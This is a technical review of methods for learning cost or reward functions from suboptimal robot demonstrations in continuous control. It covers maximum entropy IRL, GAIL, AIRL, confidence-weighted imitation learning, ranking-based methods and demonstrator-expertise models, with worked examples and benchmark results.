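# Learning cost functions from demonstrations known to be suboptimal in continuous control

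## Why standard methods reproduce a poor demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning methods use recordings of someone doing a task to infer what that person was trying to achieve. They produce a cost function, a formula that gives low scores to situations and actions the demonstrator wanted and high scores to those the demonstrator wanted to avoid. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to show than to specify. Few drivers, for example, could write down a formula for good driving. A robot can use the cost function to plan for itself, even in situations the recordings never covered. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) credits the name "inverse optimal control" to Kalman in 1964 and "inverse reinforcement learning" to Russell in 1998.

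Most of these methods assume that the demonstrator is near-optimal, which is often false. A person guiding a robot arm through a household chore may know what a good result looks like and still produce a clumsy one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argue that a learner that could recover such a person's intentions should be able to outperform that person. Existing methods mostly fail to do this because they search for a cost function that makes the recorded behaviour appear optimal.

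### The control problem and its inverse

Continuous control covers tasks in which states and actions are real numbers and not choices from a short list. For a walking robot, the state might hold the angles and speeds of the joints, and the action the torques that the motors apply. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, write the dynamics as a function F that gives each new state from the previous state and the action taken:

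x_t = F(x_{t−1}, u_t)

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. Each step has a cost or, equivalently, a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Most of the literature uses rewards. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, and its true return is that sum under the task's real reward function, which experimenters know but hide from the learner. A demonstration is suboptimal when its true return is clearly below the best achievable.

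Ordinary control, including reinforcement learning, looks for the actions that maximise the return under a given reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the actions, and it has no unique answer. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Even with that trivial answer excluded, behaviour alone provably cannot determine the reward. Every method therefore needs a further assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to their aims.

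### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues supplied the assumption that most later work inherited. A demonstrator produces trajectories at random, with the cheap ones exponentially more likely:

p(trajectory) ∝ exp(−cost(trajectory))

Two trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and a trajectory that costs one unit less than another is about 2.7 times as probable. According to Levine and Koltun, the demonstrator therefore acts almost deterministically when a lot is at stake and more randomly when the options are about equally good.

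The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the miles of motorway on a taxi route or the number of left turns. Many distributions over routes have the same average feature counts as the recorded routes. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one as close to uniform as those averages allow, and it has the exponential form above.

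In maximum likelihood fitting, the gradient for each weight is the feature's average in the demonstrations minus its average under the model. If the model's routes contain more left turns than the drivers' routes, fitting raises the cost weight on left turns. It stops when the two averages agree for every feature, which is called feature matching.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works well on good data. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 feature counts. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a baseline that picked the route with the shortest expected travel time. Experienced cab drivers are close to the competent demonstrators that the model assumes. The aim was also to predict the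 drivers' routes, which is easier than working out which routes they should have taken.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features being matched, feature matching guarantees that the learner's average return equals the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart and colleagues offer this as reassurance that the learner will perform "equivalently" to the demonstrator, but it also means that when the demonstrator's average return is poor, the learner's is equally poor.

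### A runner who wants to go faster

For example, a runner's true reward might be her speed, v. She is not very good, and her three recorded runs have speeds of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Each run is a trajectory with a single step, and the learner builds a reward from two features, v and v².

Feature matching requires the model's average speed to equal the recorded average, 0.8, and its average of v² to equal (0.16 + 0.64 + 1.44)/3, or about 0.747. Together these fix the mean at 0.8 and the variance at 0.747 − 0.64, about 0.107. If any real number can be a speed, with negative values for running backwards, the maximum entropy distribution with that mean and variance is a bell curve. Its exponent is −(v − mean)² divided by twice the variance, and the exponent is the reward. Up to a constant that makes no difference,

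R(v) = −4.7(v − 0.8)²

Under this reward the best speed is 0.8, her average, so a program that optimised it would always run at 0.8. Her slowest and fastest runs tie at −0.75. Standing still scores −3 and running at a speed of 2 scores −6.75, so the fitted reward ranks standing still above running that fast.

The fitting worked correctly, but the model can explain a speed's absence from the recordings only as the demonstrator's preference. Under the fitted reward, a run at 0.8 is therefore about 850 times as probable as a run at 2. The demonstrator's legs could not manage 2, but the model includes only the physics of the task and not her physical limits, so the fitted reward represents her inability as dislike.

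Random slips do much less harm than consistent errors. Suppose a better runner records nine runs at 2.0 and stumbles in a tenth, at 1.0. The fitted reward peaks at the mean, 1.9, so the slip moves the estimated best speed by only 5%. Because such errors are rare, most of the data still lies near the right answer, and the model treats departures from it as noise. The slow runner's errors all lie on the same side of her goal, so a thousand more recordings of her would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

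Assuming a more error-prone demonstrator does not fix this. In the model p ∝ exp(βR), a smaller β makes worse choices more probable for a given R, but the data determine only the product βR. Lowering β therefore scales up the fitted reward and leaves its peak at 0.8.

Suppose speeds range from 0 to 2 and we drop v² from the features, so that the reward can only rise or fall linearly with speed. A runner choosing speeds uniformly at random would average 1.0. Our runner averages 0.8, so the fitted weight on speed is about −0.6 and the reward is highest for standing still. Had she averaged 1.3, the weight would have been positive and the best speed would have been 2, faster than she ever ran. Maximum entropy fitting can therefore improve on a demonstrator in principle, provided the form of the reward is restricted enough and the demonstrator is already better than chance. Similarly, Chen, Paleja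 and Gombolay (2020) write in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that such methods may recover the right reward from slightly suboptimal demonstrations but in general don't produce a policy much better than the demonstrator's. A neural network reward is flexible enough to take any shape, so the fitted reward again peaks at 0.8.

Levine and Koltun relax the assumption of optimality differently. Computing the exponential model's normalising constant requires solving the whole control problem under the current reward, which is intractable when the state has many dimensions. They replace the total reward with a quadratic approximation around each recorded trajectory. The likelihood is then highest when the demonstration is near the top of a steep peak in the reward, even if other peaks are higher. Their example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly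 on a badly chosen route. This is an improvement, but our runner is not at any peak of her true reward, local or global, because running slightly faster would always have increased it. Her fitted reward is already quadratic, so the approximation is exact and gives the same curve.

### Methods that copy the behaviour

Behavioural cloning doesn't use a cost. It uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the demonstrator's actions from the recorded states. Osa and colleagues cite ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle of the 1980s whose network had a single hidden layer of five units, as an early success. The usual criticism of cloning is that small errors compound, because each one takes the robot further from the recorded states. A simpler problem with a poor demonstrator is that the actions treated as correct are wrong, so a clone of the runner trained by least squares runs at 0.8.

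Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) handles the compounding errors by comparing behaviour as a whole, using the occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proves that if a learner recovers a cost by maximum entropy fitting, with no restriction on the cost's form, and then optimises that cost, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. GAIL aims for this match directly. It alternates between training a classifier to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's and updating the learner's policy to make them harder to distinguish. A policy's expected return under any reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of its occupancy measure times the reward, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy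 measure also matches the demonstrator's true return, even if that return is poor.

GAIL leaves no usable cost behind, because at the end of successful training the classifier outputs 0.5 for everything. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the classifier so that a reward survives. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it the form

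D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes action a in state s, and f is the reward to be learned. When training succeeds, the policy equals the demonstrator's and D is one half everywhere, which forces f(s, a) to equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probability. The learned reward is a record of habit: an action scores highly because the demonstrator often took it. Fu and colleagues identify this quantity with the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average, but the identification depends on their assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. A second version of AIRL splits off a reward that depends on the state alone, so that it still works when the robot's body changes. They trained it on a healthy four-legged robot and then shrank and disabled two of the legs. The robot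 learned to crawl and scored 130, against −59 for a policy transferred from GAIL and 316 for training on the true reward. The demonstrations there came from an expert, and the change was in the body.

### What happens on simulated robots

Researchers usually test these methods on standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, Hopper has one leg, and Ant is the four-legged robot just mentioned. The goal in each task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The simulator supplies a true reward, so experimenters can train an expert program on it, hide the reward, and measure how much of the expert's performance a learner recovers from recordings.

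When the demonstrations are good, standard methods recover most or all of the demonstrator's performance. Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 expert demonstrations. On Ant, the expert scored 1,538, GAIL 1,359 and AIRL 1,239. On HalfCheetah, the expert scored 1,811, GAIL 1,643 and AIRL 1,840. Benchmarks like this treat the expert's score as the target, so they cannot show what happens when the demonstrator is bad.

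Brown and colleagues tested two imitation methods on poor demonstrations. To make the demonstrations, they trained a policy on the true reward for a short time, saved it every five training steps, recorded one run from each saved version, and kept only the worst runs. They gave the whole set to GAIL, and only the best run in the set to a form of behavioural cloning that infers actions from states. The table shows the distance travelled, where "Achievable" is the distance a policy reached when trained on the true reward.

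| Task and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | Achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 runs | 12.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 runs | 89.9 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 runs | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 runs | 8.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 runs | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 runs | 54.6 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

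On HalfCheetah and Ant, both methods stayed below the best demonstration and far below what the robot could do. The theory predicts some of that gap, since GAIL should match the average of its demonstrations rather than the best one. Ordinary training failure probably explains some of it too, because 5.8 against 54.6 on Ant looks worse than faithful copying would produce.

Hopper is the exception. GAIL beat the best demonstration there with both sets, and by a factor of two with the worse one. Brown and colleagues do not explain why. GAIL matches occupancy only approximately, and one guess is that a small accidental gain in balance might add a lot of distance on a one-legged robot. The ceiling in the theorem applies to perfect matching, so an imperfect match can perform above or below it, but nothing in the method favors performing above it.

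### Four ways of falling short

"Suboptimal" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

Occasional error, such as a good runner stumbling one time in ten, is the mild case. It needs little more than maximum entropy fitting, which was designed to handle it. Brown and colleagues grant that this method is robust to "limited and occasional suboptimality".

When a demonstrator is uniformly mediocre, like a runner who is always slow, every recording falls short in the same direction. Averaging the recordings therefore cannot cancel the error, and no single one is clearly more trustworthy than the rest.

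Demonstrations from a mix of good and bad demonstrators include some better behavior, but fitting a cost to all of them together can miss it. For example, if one person's runs are at speed 2.0 and an equal number of another's are at 0.4, a cost fitted with v and v² puts the best speed at 1.2, which neither person ran. If most of the demonstrators are experts, a learner can detect the bad runs as anomalies, and Brown and colleagues mention earlier methods that do this. Without an expert majority, the learner may mistake the good runs for anomalies.

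An outright failure is an attempt that misses the goal altogether, such as a run that ends in a fall at the starting line. It is useful evidence about what to avoid, but only if it is identified as a failure. Standard fitting treats it as another example of what the demonstrator wanted. Adding two falls, recorded as speeds of 0, to the slow runner's three recordings would lower the inferred best speed from 0.8 to 0.48.

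The recordings do not always show which of these applies. Speeds of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 could come from one mediocre runner or from three people of different ability. They could also come from a patient in rehabilitation whose doctor told her to keep to 0.8, in which case the fitted reward is right.

To separate these readings, a learner needs information that the recordings do not contain. Sometimes this is a fact about the task. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner who knows which features count in favour and which count against can be guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. More often it is a fact about the demonstrations. A coach who watched the runner could give each moment of each run a confidence score, the probability that it came from an optimal runner, or she could simply rank the runs from worst to best. Without a coach, an experimenter can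 train a program to imitate the runs, then inject noise by replacing some of its actions with random ones, assuming that noisier runs are worse. Someone can also label the runs that failed, or state a limit on how bad the demonstrator is, such as the most her return can fall below the best possible.

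## Confidence scores: weighting demonstrations by quality

Scoring each moment of a demonstration lets the learner trust some parts more than others. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for continuous control in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*. They assume that the demonstrations mix state-action pairs from an optimal policy with pairs from worse policies. The confidence score r(x) is the probability that a state-action pair x came from the optimal policy.

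Confidence scores are useful because judging how well a task was done is easier than doing it well, so the people who supply the scores need not be experts at the task. Wu and colleagues give the example of basketball, where a keen spectator can recognize a bad pass without having the reflexes or fingertip control to make a better one.

### From scores to weights

Let p(x) be the distribution of all the recorded samples, good and bad together, and let α be the fraction that came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule says that the probability of x given that the source was optimal equals the probability that the source was optimal given x, times the probability of x, divided by the overall probability of an optimal source. In symbols,

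p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x) / α

The average confidence r(x) over all the samples is α, the overall probability that a sample is optimal. The learner can therefore use the mixed set, weighting each sample by r(x)/α, and doesn't need a separate set of expert recordings.

Suppose there are 100 samples, 20 with a confidence of 0.9 and 80 with a confidence of 0.1. The average confidence is α = (18 + 8)/100 = 0.26. Dividing each sample's confidence by α gives the high-confidence samples a weight of about 3.5 each and the others about 0.38 each. The 20 high-confidence samples are 20% of the data but get 69% of the total weight. The other 80 get the remaining 31%, which is correct if the scores are accurate, because about eight of them would then have come from the optimal policy.

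Weighting slightly improves the reward fitted to the slow runner from the previous section. Her recorded speeds were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and maximum entropy fitting with the features v and v² put the best speed at their average, 0.8. If a coach gives the three runs confidences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the fitted reward peaks at the weighted average, 1.03. If only the fastest run gets any confidence, the peak moves to 1.2.

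A coach who applied the definition strictly would score all three runs zero, because none came from an optimal runner. Then α would also be zero, and the formula, which divides by α, would be undefined. The identity assumes that some of the data is optimal, but a uniformly mediocre demonstrator supplies none. In practice, people score such data by relative quality, which gives sensible weights but no longer guarantees that the weighted data matches an optimal policy.

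### Filling in the missing scores

Scoring every sample would take a long time, since a robot may record thousands in a few minutes. Wu and colleagues score a fifth of the data and propose two ways to use the rest.

Two-step importance weighting imitation learning, or 2IWIL, predicts the missing scores and then applies the weights. It begins by averaging the known scores to estimate α. It then trains a classifier g to separate optimal samples from the others, counting a sample with confidence 0.9 as nine-tenths of a positive example and one-tenth of a negative one. If ℓ(g) is the loss when a sample counts as positive and ℓ(−g) the loss when it counts as negative, the classifier minimises

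E_scored[ r(ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) + (1 − b) ℓ(−g) ] + b E_unscored[ ℓ(−g) ]

The constant b moves part of the estimate from the scored samples to the unscored ones. Both groups come from the same distribution, so the expected value of ℓ(−g) is the same in each, and b doesn't change the expected loss that the classifier is trained to minimise. Using the larger group makes the estimate less noisy. Wu and colleagues set b to the unscored share of the data, which was 0.8 in their experiments. The loss must also have a minimiser that can be read as a probability. This allows the logistic loss but rules out the hinge loss, which many classifiers use.

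Once every sample has a score, 2IWIL runs GAIL, weighting each demonstrated sample by r/α. The first step, scoring, is the weak point because GAIL cannot correct the classifier's errors.

The second method, IC-GAIL, does not predict scores. It uses the recordings as they are, a mixture of α parts optimal behaviour and 1 − α parts bad behaviour, and builds a second mixture from α parts of the learner's own behaviour and 1 − α parts of the same bad behaviour. It then trains the learner until a classifier cannot distinguish the two mixtures. Because the bad parts are identical, the mixtures can only match if the learner's behaviour is optimal. The scored samples supply the bad part of the second mixture, with a sample of score r given weight (1 − r)/(1 − α).

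When α, the learner's share of its mixture, is small, improving the learner barely changes the classifier's output. Wu and colleagues therefore raise this share to at least 0.7, and they acknowledge that doing so biases the objective. In theory, the bias is large. Their data was one-third optimal, so with a share of 0.7, the learner's mixture matches the demonstrations only when about 52% of the learner's behaviour is non-optimal.

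Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, a walking robot and a swimming one. The demonstrations came in equal parts from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones. Both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 1, IC-GAIL came close to 1 on four of the five tasks despite its biased objective, a result the theory does not explain. GAIL trained with weights on only the scored fifth of the samples beat unweighted GAIL on the same samples in every task, so the scores help, but it levelled off well short of optimal. Results were worse on the walking robot, where weighted GAIL reached only 0.2. Wu and colleagues suspect that there were too few scored samples.

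The confidence scores in these experiments came from a classifier trained in advance on the demonstrations, not from people. Training such a classifier requires labels showing which samples were optimal. To imitate a less reliable judge, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the scores on Ant, and both methods still performed well. This noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it tends to average out over many samples. The test does not cover consistent errors, such as a coach always marking down an unusual but effective stride. Collecting more scores would only reinforce errors of this kind.

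### Learning the scores from a few rankings

People find it hard to give probabilities, and two judges may use the scale differently. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, CAIL, that needs them only to rank some of the runs. CAIL treats the weight on each sample as an unknown and learns it during training.

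CAIL has two losses. The inner loss is the ordinary AIRL loss on the weighted recordings, and minimising it produces a policy and a reward. The outer loss measures how well the learned reward matches the ranking of the runs, by summing the reward along each ranked run and comparing the totals in pairs. Each pair in the wrong order adds the difference between its two totals to the loss, and pairs in the right order add nothing.

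In each round of training, the program takes a trial step on the inner loss with the current weights. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the outer loss through that step. It adjusts the weights to reduce the outer loss, discards the trial step, and takes a real one with the new weights. A sample gains weight if weighting it more heavily would make the learned reward order the ranked runs more accurately.

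The outer loss must be given the correct order, by true return, of some of the recorded runs. It doesn't need to be given confidence scores or reward values, and nobody has to judge the learner's own attempts. Zhang and colleagues ranked 10 of 200 runs in their main experiments. They also varied the number of ranked runs on Reacher, a two-link arm that has to touch a target. CAIL's average return there was −7.8 with all 200 runs ranked and −8.0 with only two.

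The second figure is surprisingly good. Unweighted AIRL scored −25.9 on the same task in the main experiments. Two ranked runs give only one comparison, and once the learned reward gets it right, the outer loss falls to essentially zero and no longer drives changes in the weights. It's hard to see how one comparison could account for so large a gain, and the test covers only one simple arm.

In the table, 2IWIL also runs on top of AIRL, and the last row gives the best-performing policy on each task. Higher numbers are better. Both arms had to carry a bottle past an obstacle to a platform.

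| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −63 | −34 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −121 | −52 |
| AIRL, unweighted | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237 | −598 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −350 | −550 |
| Best policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 |

CAIL performed best on every task, although its margin over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10). The comparison also put 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues had rankings but no confidence scores and so gave these two methods evenly spaced scores, from 1 for the best-ranked run to 0 for the worst. They acknowledge that these scores are probably inaccurate. The table therefore shows that CAIL makes better use of rankings, but it doesn't show which method would do best if a judge could supply good probabilities.

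Zhang and colleagues also prove that training never increases the outer loss under certain conditions, mainly that a step which improves the inner loss should also tend to improve the outer one. Even then, the guarantee concerns only the ordering of the ranked runs, and many rewards that otherwise differ can order ten runs correctly.

### Borrowing scores from another robot

Sometimes confidence scores already exist for a similar robot. An engineer may have scored demonstrations in a simulator, where the true reward is available, and want to use those scores for a real arm. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, transfer scores between robots even when their states and actions have different numbers of dimensions.

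The method first trains two networks on the source robot, whose demonstrations have confidence scores. An encoder turns each state and action into a list of features, and a decoder predicts the confidence score from those features. The method then freezes both networks and trains a new encoder for the target robot until a classifier can no longer distinguish the target's features from the source's. The frozen decoder can then use the new encoder's features to score the target's demonstrations.

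Cao and colleagues match short sequences of several lengths, because matching single moments might confuse two different ones. In their example of two robots making burgers, placing the bottom bun could match placing the top one if each moment is looked at alone, but only the bottom bun comes before the patty. Cao and colleagues also match the distribution of the predicted scores.

The method transferred confidence scores well from a four-legged ant to a five-legged one. GAIL without weights scored 508 on the five-legged ant, compared with 1,556 using transferred confidence scores and 1,623 using the target's true ones. On a simulated arm with two of its seven joints disabled, transfer raised the success rate from 43% to 93%, compared with 100% using true scores. The arm's state included the position of its hand, which means the same thing on both robots. In a second test with a different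 mix of demonstrations, the state included only joint positions, speeds and torques. Transfer reached 52% success, compared with 21% for GAIL and 60% using true scores.

All this assumes that the two robots correspond, so that each action of one has a counterpart with the same effect on the other. Matching the score distributions also assumes that the two sets of demonstrations are of similar overall quality. If the target's demonstrators were much worse, forcing the distributions to agree would score their demonstrations too highly. When Cao and colleagues made the source's mix of good and bad runs less and less like the target's, the five-legged ant's return fell modestly, from 1,525 to 1,346.

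### Filtering bad moments or penalising them

A sample with a confidence score of zero can either be left out of training or used to penalise the behaviour it shows. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two options in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, using demonstrations in which people steered a simulated arm towards an object with a hand controller. The data consisted of 30 quick successes, 30 slow successes and 30 failures.

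Their method, CIQL, builds on an algorithm called IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn trains a single function, Q, that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and both a policy and a reward can be calculated from it. One version, CIQL-E, weights the samples as 2IWIL does. The other, CIQL-A, matches mixtures as IC-GAIL does. If w is the confidence score, ρ_E the occupancy measure of the demonstrations and ρ_π that of the learner, the two versions lead to these rewards:

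CIQL-E: r = 2(1 − αρ_π / (wρ_E))

CIQL-A: r = 2(w − αρ_π / ρ_E)

When w is zero, the expression in CIQL-E is undefined and the sample's term in the training objective has zero weight, so the recordings don't affect the reward there. In CIQL-A, the reward is instead −2αρ_π/ρ_E, which is negative wherever the learner repeats the bad move.

Penalising worked better. Averaged over eight combinations of the data, CIQL-A raised the success rate by 40.3 percentage points over plain IQ-Learn, while CIQL-E raised it by 30.1. CIQL-A was faster too, finishing a hundred attempts in 178 seconds, compared with 255 for CIQL-E and 346 for IQ-Learn.

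Bu and colleagues also examined the recovered rewards directly, which few of the studies here do. Shorter demonstrations were better, so a good reward should give them higher totals. The correlation between a demonstration's length and its total reward was −0.92 under CIQL-A and +0.46 under CIQL-E, which means that CIQL-E tended to score longer, worse demonstrations higher. Part of this difference arises because a reward that is positive at most steps adds up to more over a longer run, while a mostly negative one adds up to less. But CIQL-E's misranking still matters to anyone who wants the cost itself, even though the policy it learned was fairly good.

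The scores came from a geometric rule. A movement straight towards the object scored highest, and one that deviated by more than a set angle counted as noise. The best limit was between 20° and 60°. The rule requires the object's position and a designer who knows that the arm should go straight there, although Bu and colleagues describe the scores as costless. Writing such a rule is close to writing the cost function by hand for this stage of the task, and the rule would fail if an obstacle were in the way. Penalising movements labelled as noise also makes wrong scores more damaging. When the limit was 10°, the rule labelled some good movements as noise, and CIQL-A performed worse because it had learned to avoid them.

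### Scoring the demonstrator

If several people gave the demonstrations and the dataset identifies who gave each one, the learner can estimate one skill level per person. This needs far less labelling than scoring every sample, but it requires an assumption about how people fall short of optimal behaviour.

VILD (Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2020) treats suboptimality as noise. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires all the actions in a demonstration to come from the same noisy distribution, with a sufficiently small variance. A demonstrator who tires halfway through would violate this requirement. ILEED, from 2022, also models demonstrators as noisy versions of an expert. It extends behavioural cloning, so it learns a policy without accounting for the robot's dynamics.

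*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) presents IRLEED, which models two ways a demonstrator can be wrong. It assumes that demonstrator i acts on a reward r + ε_i instead of the true reward r, where ε_i is the person's consistent bias about what is worth doing. A precision β_i describes how reliably they choose the actions they believe are best. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β_i Q_i), where Q_i is its long-run value under the biased reward.

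IRLEED fits the shared reward, the biases and the precisions together. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, IRLEED adjusts each person's bias to reduce the mismatch between the feature totals in that person's recordings and those the model predicts for them. It updates the shared reward using the sum of these mismatches, each multiplied by that person's precision, so erratic demonstrators have less influence.

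The likelihood alone allows a solution in which the shared reward is zero and each demonstrator has a complete private reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large biases, but they state that the solution isn't unique and that they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward. The penalty makes the shared reward roughly an average of what the demonstrators appear to want. Suppose three equally consistent people run at about 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and all of them want to go faster. The smallest biases that fit give a shared reward that peaks at 0.8, as before. Averaging removes biases that point in different directions but keeps any that the whole group shares. Fitting precisions alone can also fail. The later discussion of theory covers a counterexample to maximum entropy fitting with a separate noise level for each demonstrator.

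IRLEED could outperform all of its demonstrators when they were simulated. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it on Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft. Both normally allow only a few actions, which makes them easier than continuous control. With three imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.55 times the best demonstrator's return on Cartpole and 1.28 times on Lunar Lander, while IQ-Learn achieved 0.97 and 0.68 times. However, these demonstrators suited IRLEED almost perfectly. Beliaev and Pedarsani made them by adding random biases and random choices to a well-trained program, so their errors were independent and centred on the right answer.

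The result on MuJoCo's Hopper was more modest. The data consisted of one run each from an expert, a half-trained program and a barely trained one, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED beat IQ-Learn on the mixture but did worse than training on the expert's run alone. The recovered reward was checked only in a small grid world, where IRLEED removed a false preference for one corner that ordinary maximum entropy fitting had learned from the demonstrators.

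### Weighting robot data by progress

Recent work on household robots applies weights to much larger and messier collections of recordings. Folding a T-shirt takes many steps, the cloth lies differently each time, and operators vary in skill. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate from video of the robot how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and use the estimates to decide which moments to copy.

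Labeling progress by elapsed time works badly because some operators flatten a shirt much faster than others, so the same fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. For SARM, annotators instead mark where each subtask begins and ends. The program then calculates each subtask's average share of the total time across the whole collection, and spreads progress evenly within the subtask. If flattening comes first and takes half the time on average, a shirt halfway through flattening is at 0.25, whether it took ten seconds or a minute to get there.

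Training then uses weighted behavioural cloning. The program weights each short chunk of a recording by the change in estimated progress from its start to its end. A chunk gets a weight of 0 if estimated progress falls and 1 if it rises by more than a set threshold. Smaller gains get a weight in between, depending on how they compare with the average gain.

With these weights, the robot folded 83% of shirts that started flat and 67% of those that started crumpled, compared with 8% and 0% under ordinary behavioural cloning. The progress model correctly classified 35 of 36 real robot runs into three classes, while an earlier model, ReWiND, classified 27 correctly.

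Progress differs from confidence in the earlier sense, because a clumsy movement that advances the task gets full weight while a sensible step back to smooth out a crease may get none. The labels also reflect how these operators divided their time, including any habits they shared. But annotators can mark subtasks in a video far more easily than they can estimate the probability that a particular wrist movement was optimal.

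### Which methods produce a cost

Most of these methods were built to produce a good policy, and several leave no cost that an engineer could inspect or use again.

| Method | What gets a score | Information from outside | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL | Each state and action | Probabilities for some samples | Policy; a reward too if built on AIRL |
| IC-GAIL | Each state and action | Probabilities for some samples | Policy |
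| CAIL | Each state and action | The order of a few runs | Policy and reward |
| Confidence transfer | Each state and action | Scores from a corresponding robot | Policy |
| CIQL | Each movement | The target's position and an angle | Policy and reward |
| ILEED | Each demonstrator | Who made each recording | Policy |
| IRLEED | Each demonstrator | Who made each recording | Policy and shared reward |
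| Cloning with SARM | Each short chunk | Subtask boundaries | Policy |

Even with weighted data, GAIL does not produce a usable cost. A method built on AIRL keeps a reward, but in its basic form that reward only reflects what the demonstrator tends to do. With weighted data, it reflects the behavior of a hypothetical demonstrator who performs the good samples more often. SARM has a reward model, but it is built from human annotations before training starts, and cloning produces only the robot's policy.

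### Whether weighting can beat the best demonstration

Confidence scores multiply p(x), so if no demonstrator ran at a speed of 2, the probability of that speed is zero both before and after weighting. A learner that only matches the weighted data is therefore not trained to run at 2. In that sense, the common claim that weighting cannot go beyond the best behaviour in the data is right.

Weighting demonstrations by confidence can produce a policy that outperforms the best complete run in the data. If one runner starts well and fades, and another starts badly and finishes well, scoring individual moments can give more weight to the first runner's start and the second runner's finish, and the combination beats both recordings. Zhang and colleagues removed the optimal runs from their Ant data, and CAIL still did significantly better than the other learners. This is consistent with such recombination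 but does not prove that CAIL beat its best demonstration. Removing noise can also improve on the demonstrations, because a demonstrator who usually chooses well but slips at random has a lower return than a policy that always makes her usual choice.

Recombination works only if the good moments connect, because a robot can't finish well from a state it never reaches. If a judge gave all the weight to the last few metres of a race, no policy could match the weighted data, because every runner has to cover the earlier metres first.

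A cost can do better than a policy that matches the data, because an engineer can optimise it over behaviour that nobody recorded. Whether this helps depends on the form of the cost. The coach's scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 raise the slow runner's average speed to 1.03. With the features v and v², the weighted reward peaks at that same speed. With v alone and speeds between 0 and 2, the best speed under the unweighted fit was 0, because her unweighted average was below the 1.0 average of random running. The weighted average is slightly above 1.0, so the fitted weight on speed becomes slightly positive, at about 0.1, and the best speed is now 2, far faster than she ever ran.

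In this example, the scores determine only whether reward rises or falls, and the rest follows from the assumption that it does so in a straight line. Slightly different scores could reverse the direction. If the coach had given the three runs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the weighted average would have been 0.97, and the same program would have produced a runner that stands still. CAIL's outer loss constrains the reward more directly by requiring it to rank better runs above worse ones. Another method, T-REX, learns its reward from such comparisons alone.

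## Rankings: learning a cost from which attempts were better

A ranking orders trajectories from worst to best but does not measure how much better each one is. To rank the slow runner's attempts at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, a coach only has to pick out the best and the worst. Giving confidence scores is harder. In the earlier example, a small change in the scores determined whether the program ran as fast as it could or stood still. Both sets of scores put the runs in the same order, so a method that uses only the order would learn the same reward from either set.

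Rankings also suit a demonstrator who never performs well. Confidence weighting assumes that some of the data came from an optimal policy, whereas a ranking only requires some runs to be better than others. However, a ranking doesn't record how good the runs were or how much they differed, so the coach cannot express that 1.2 was barely better than 0.8, or that all three runs were terrible.

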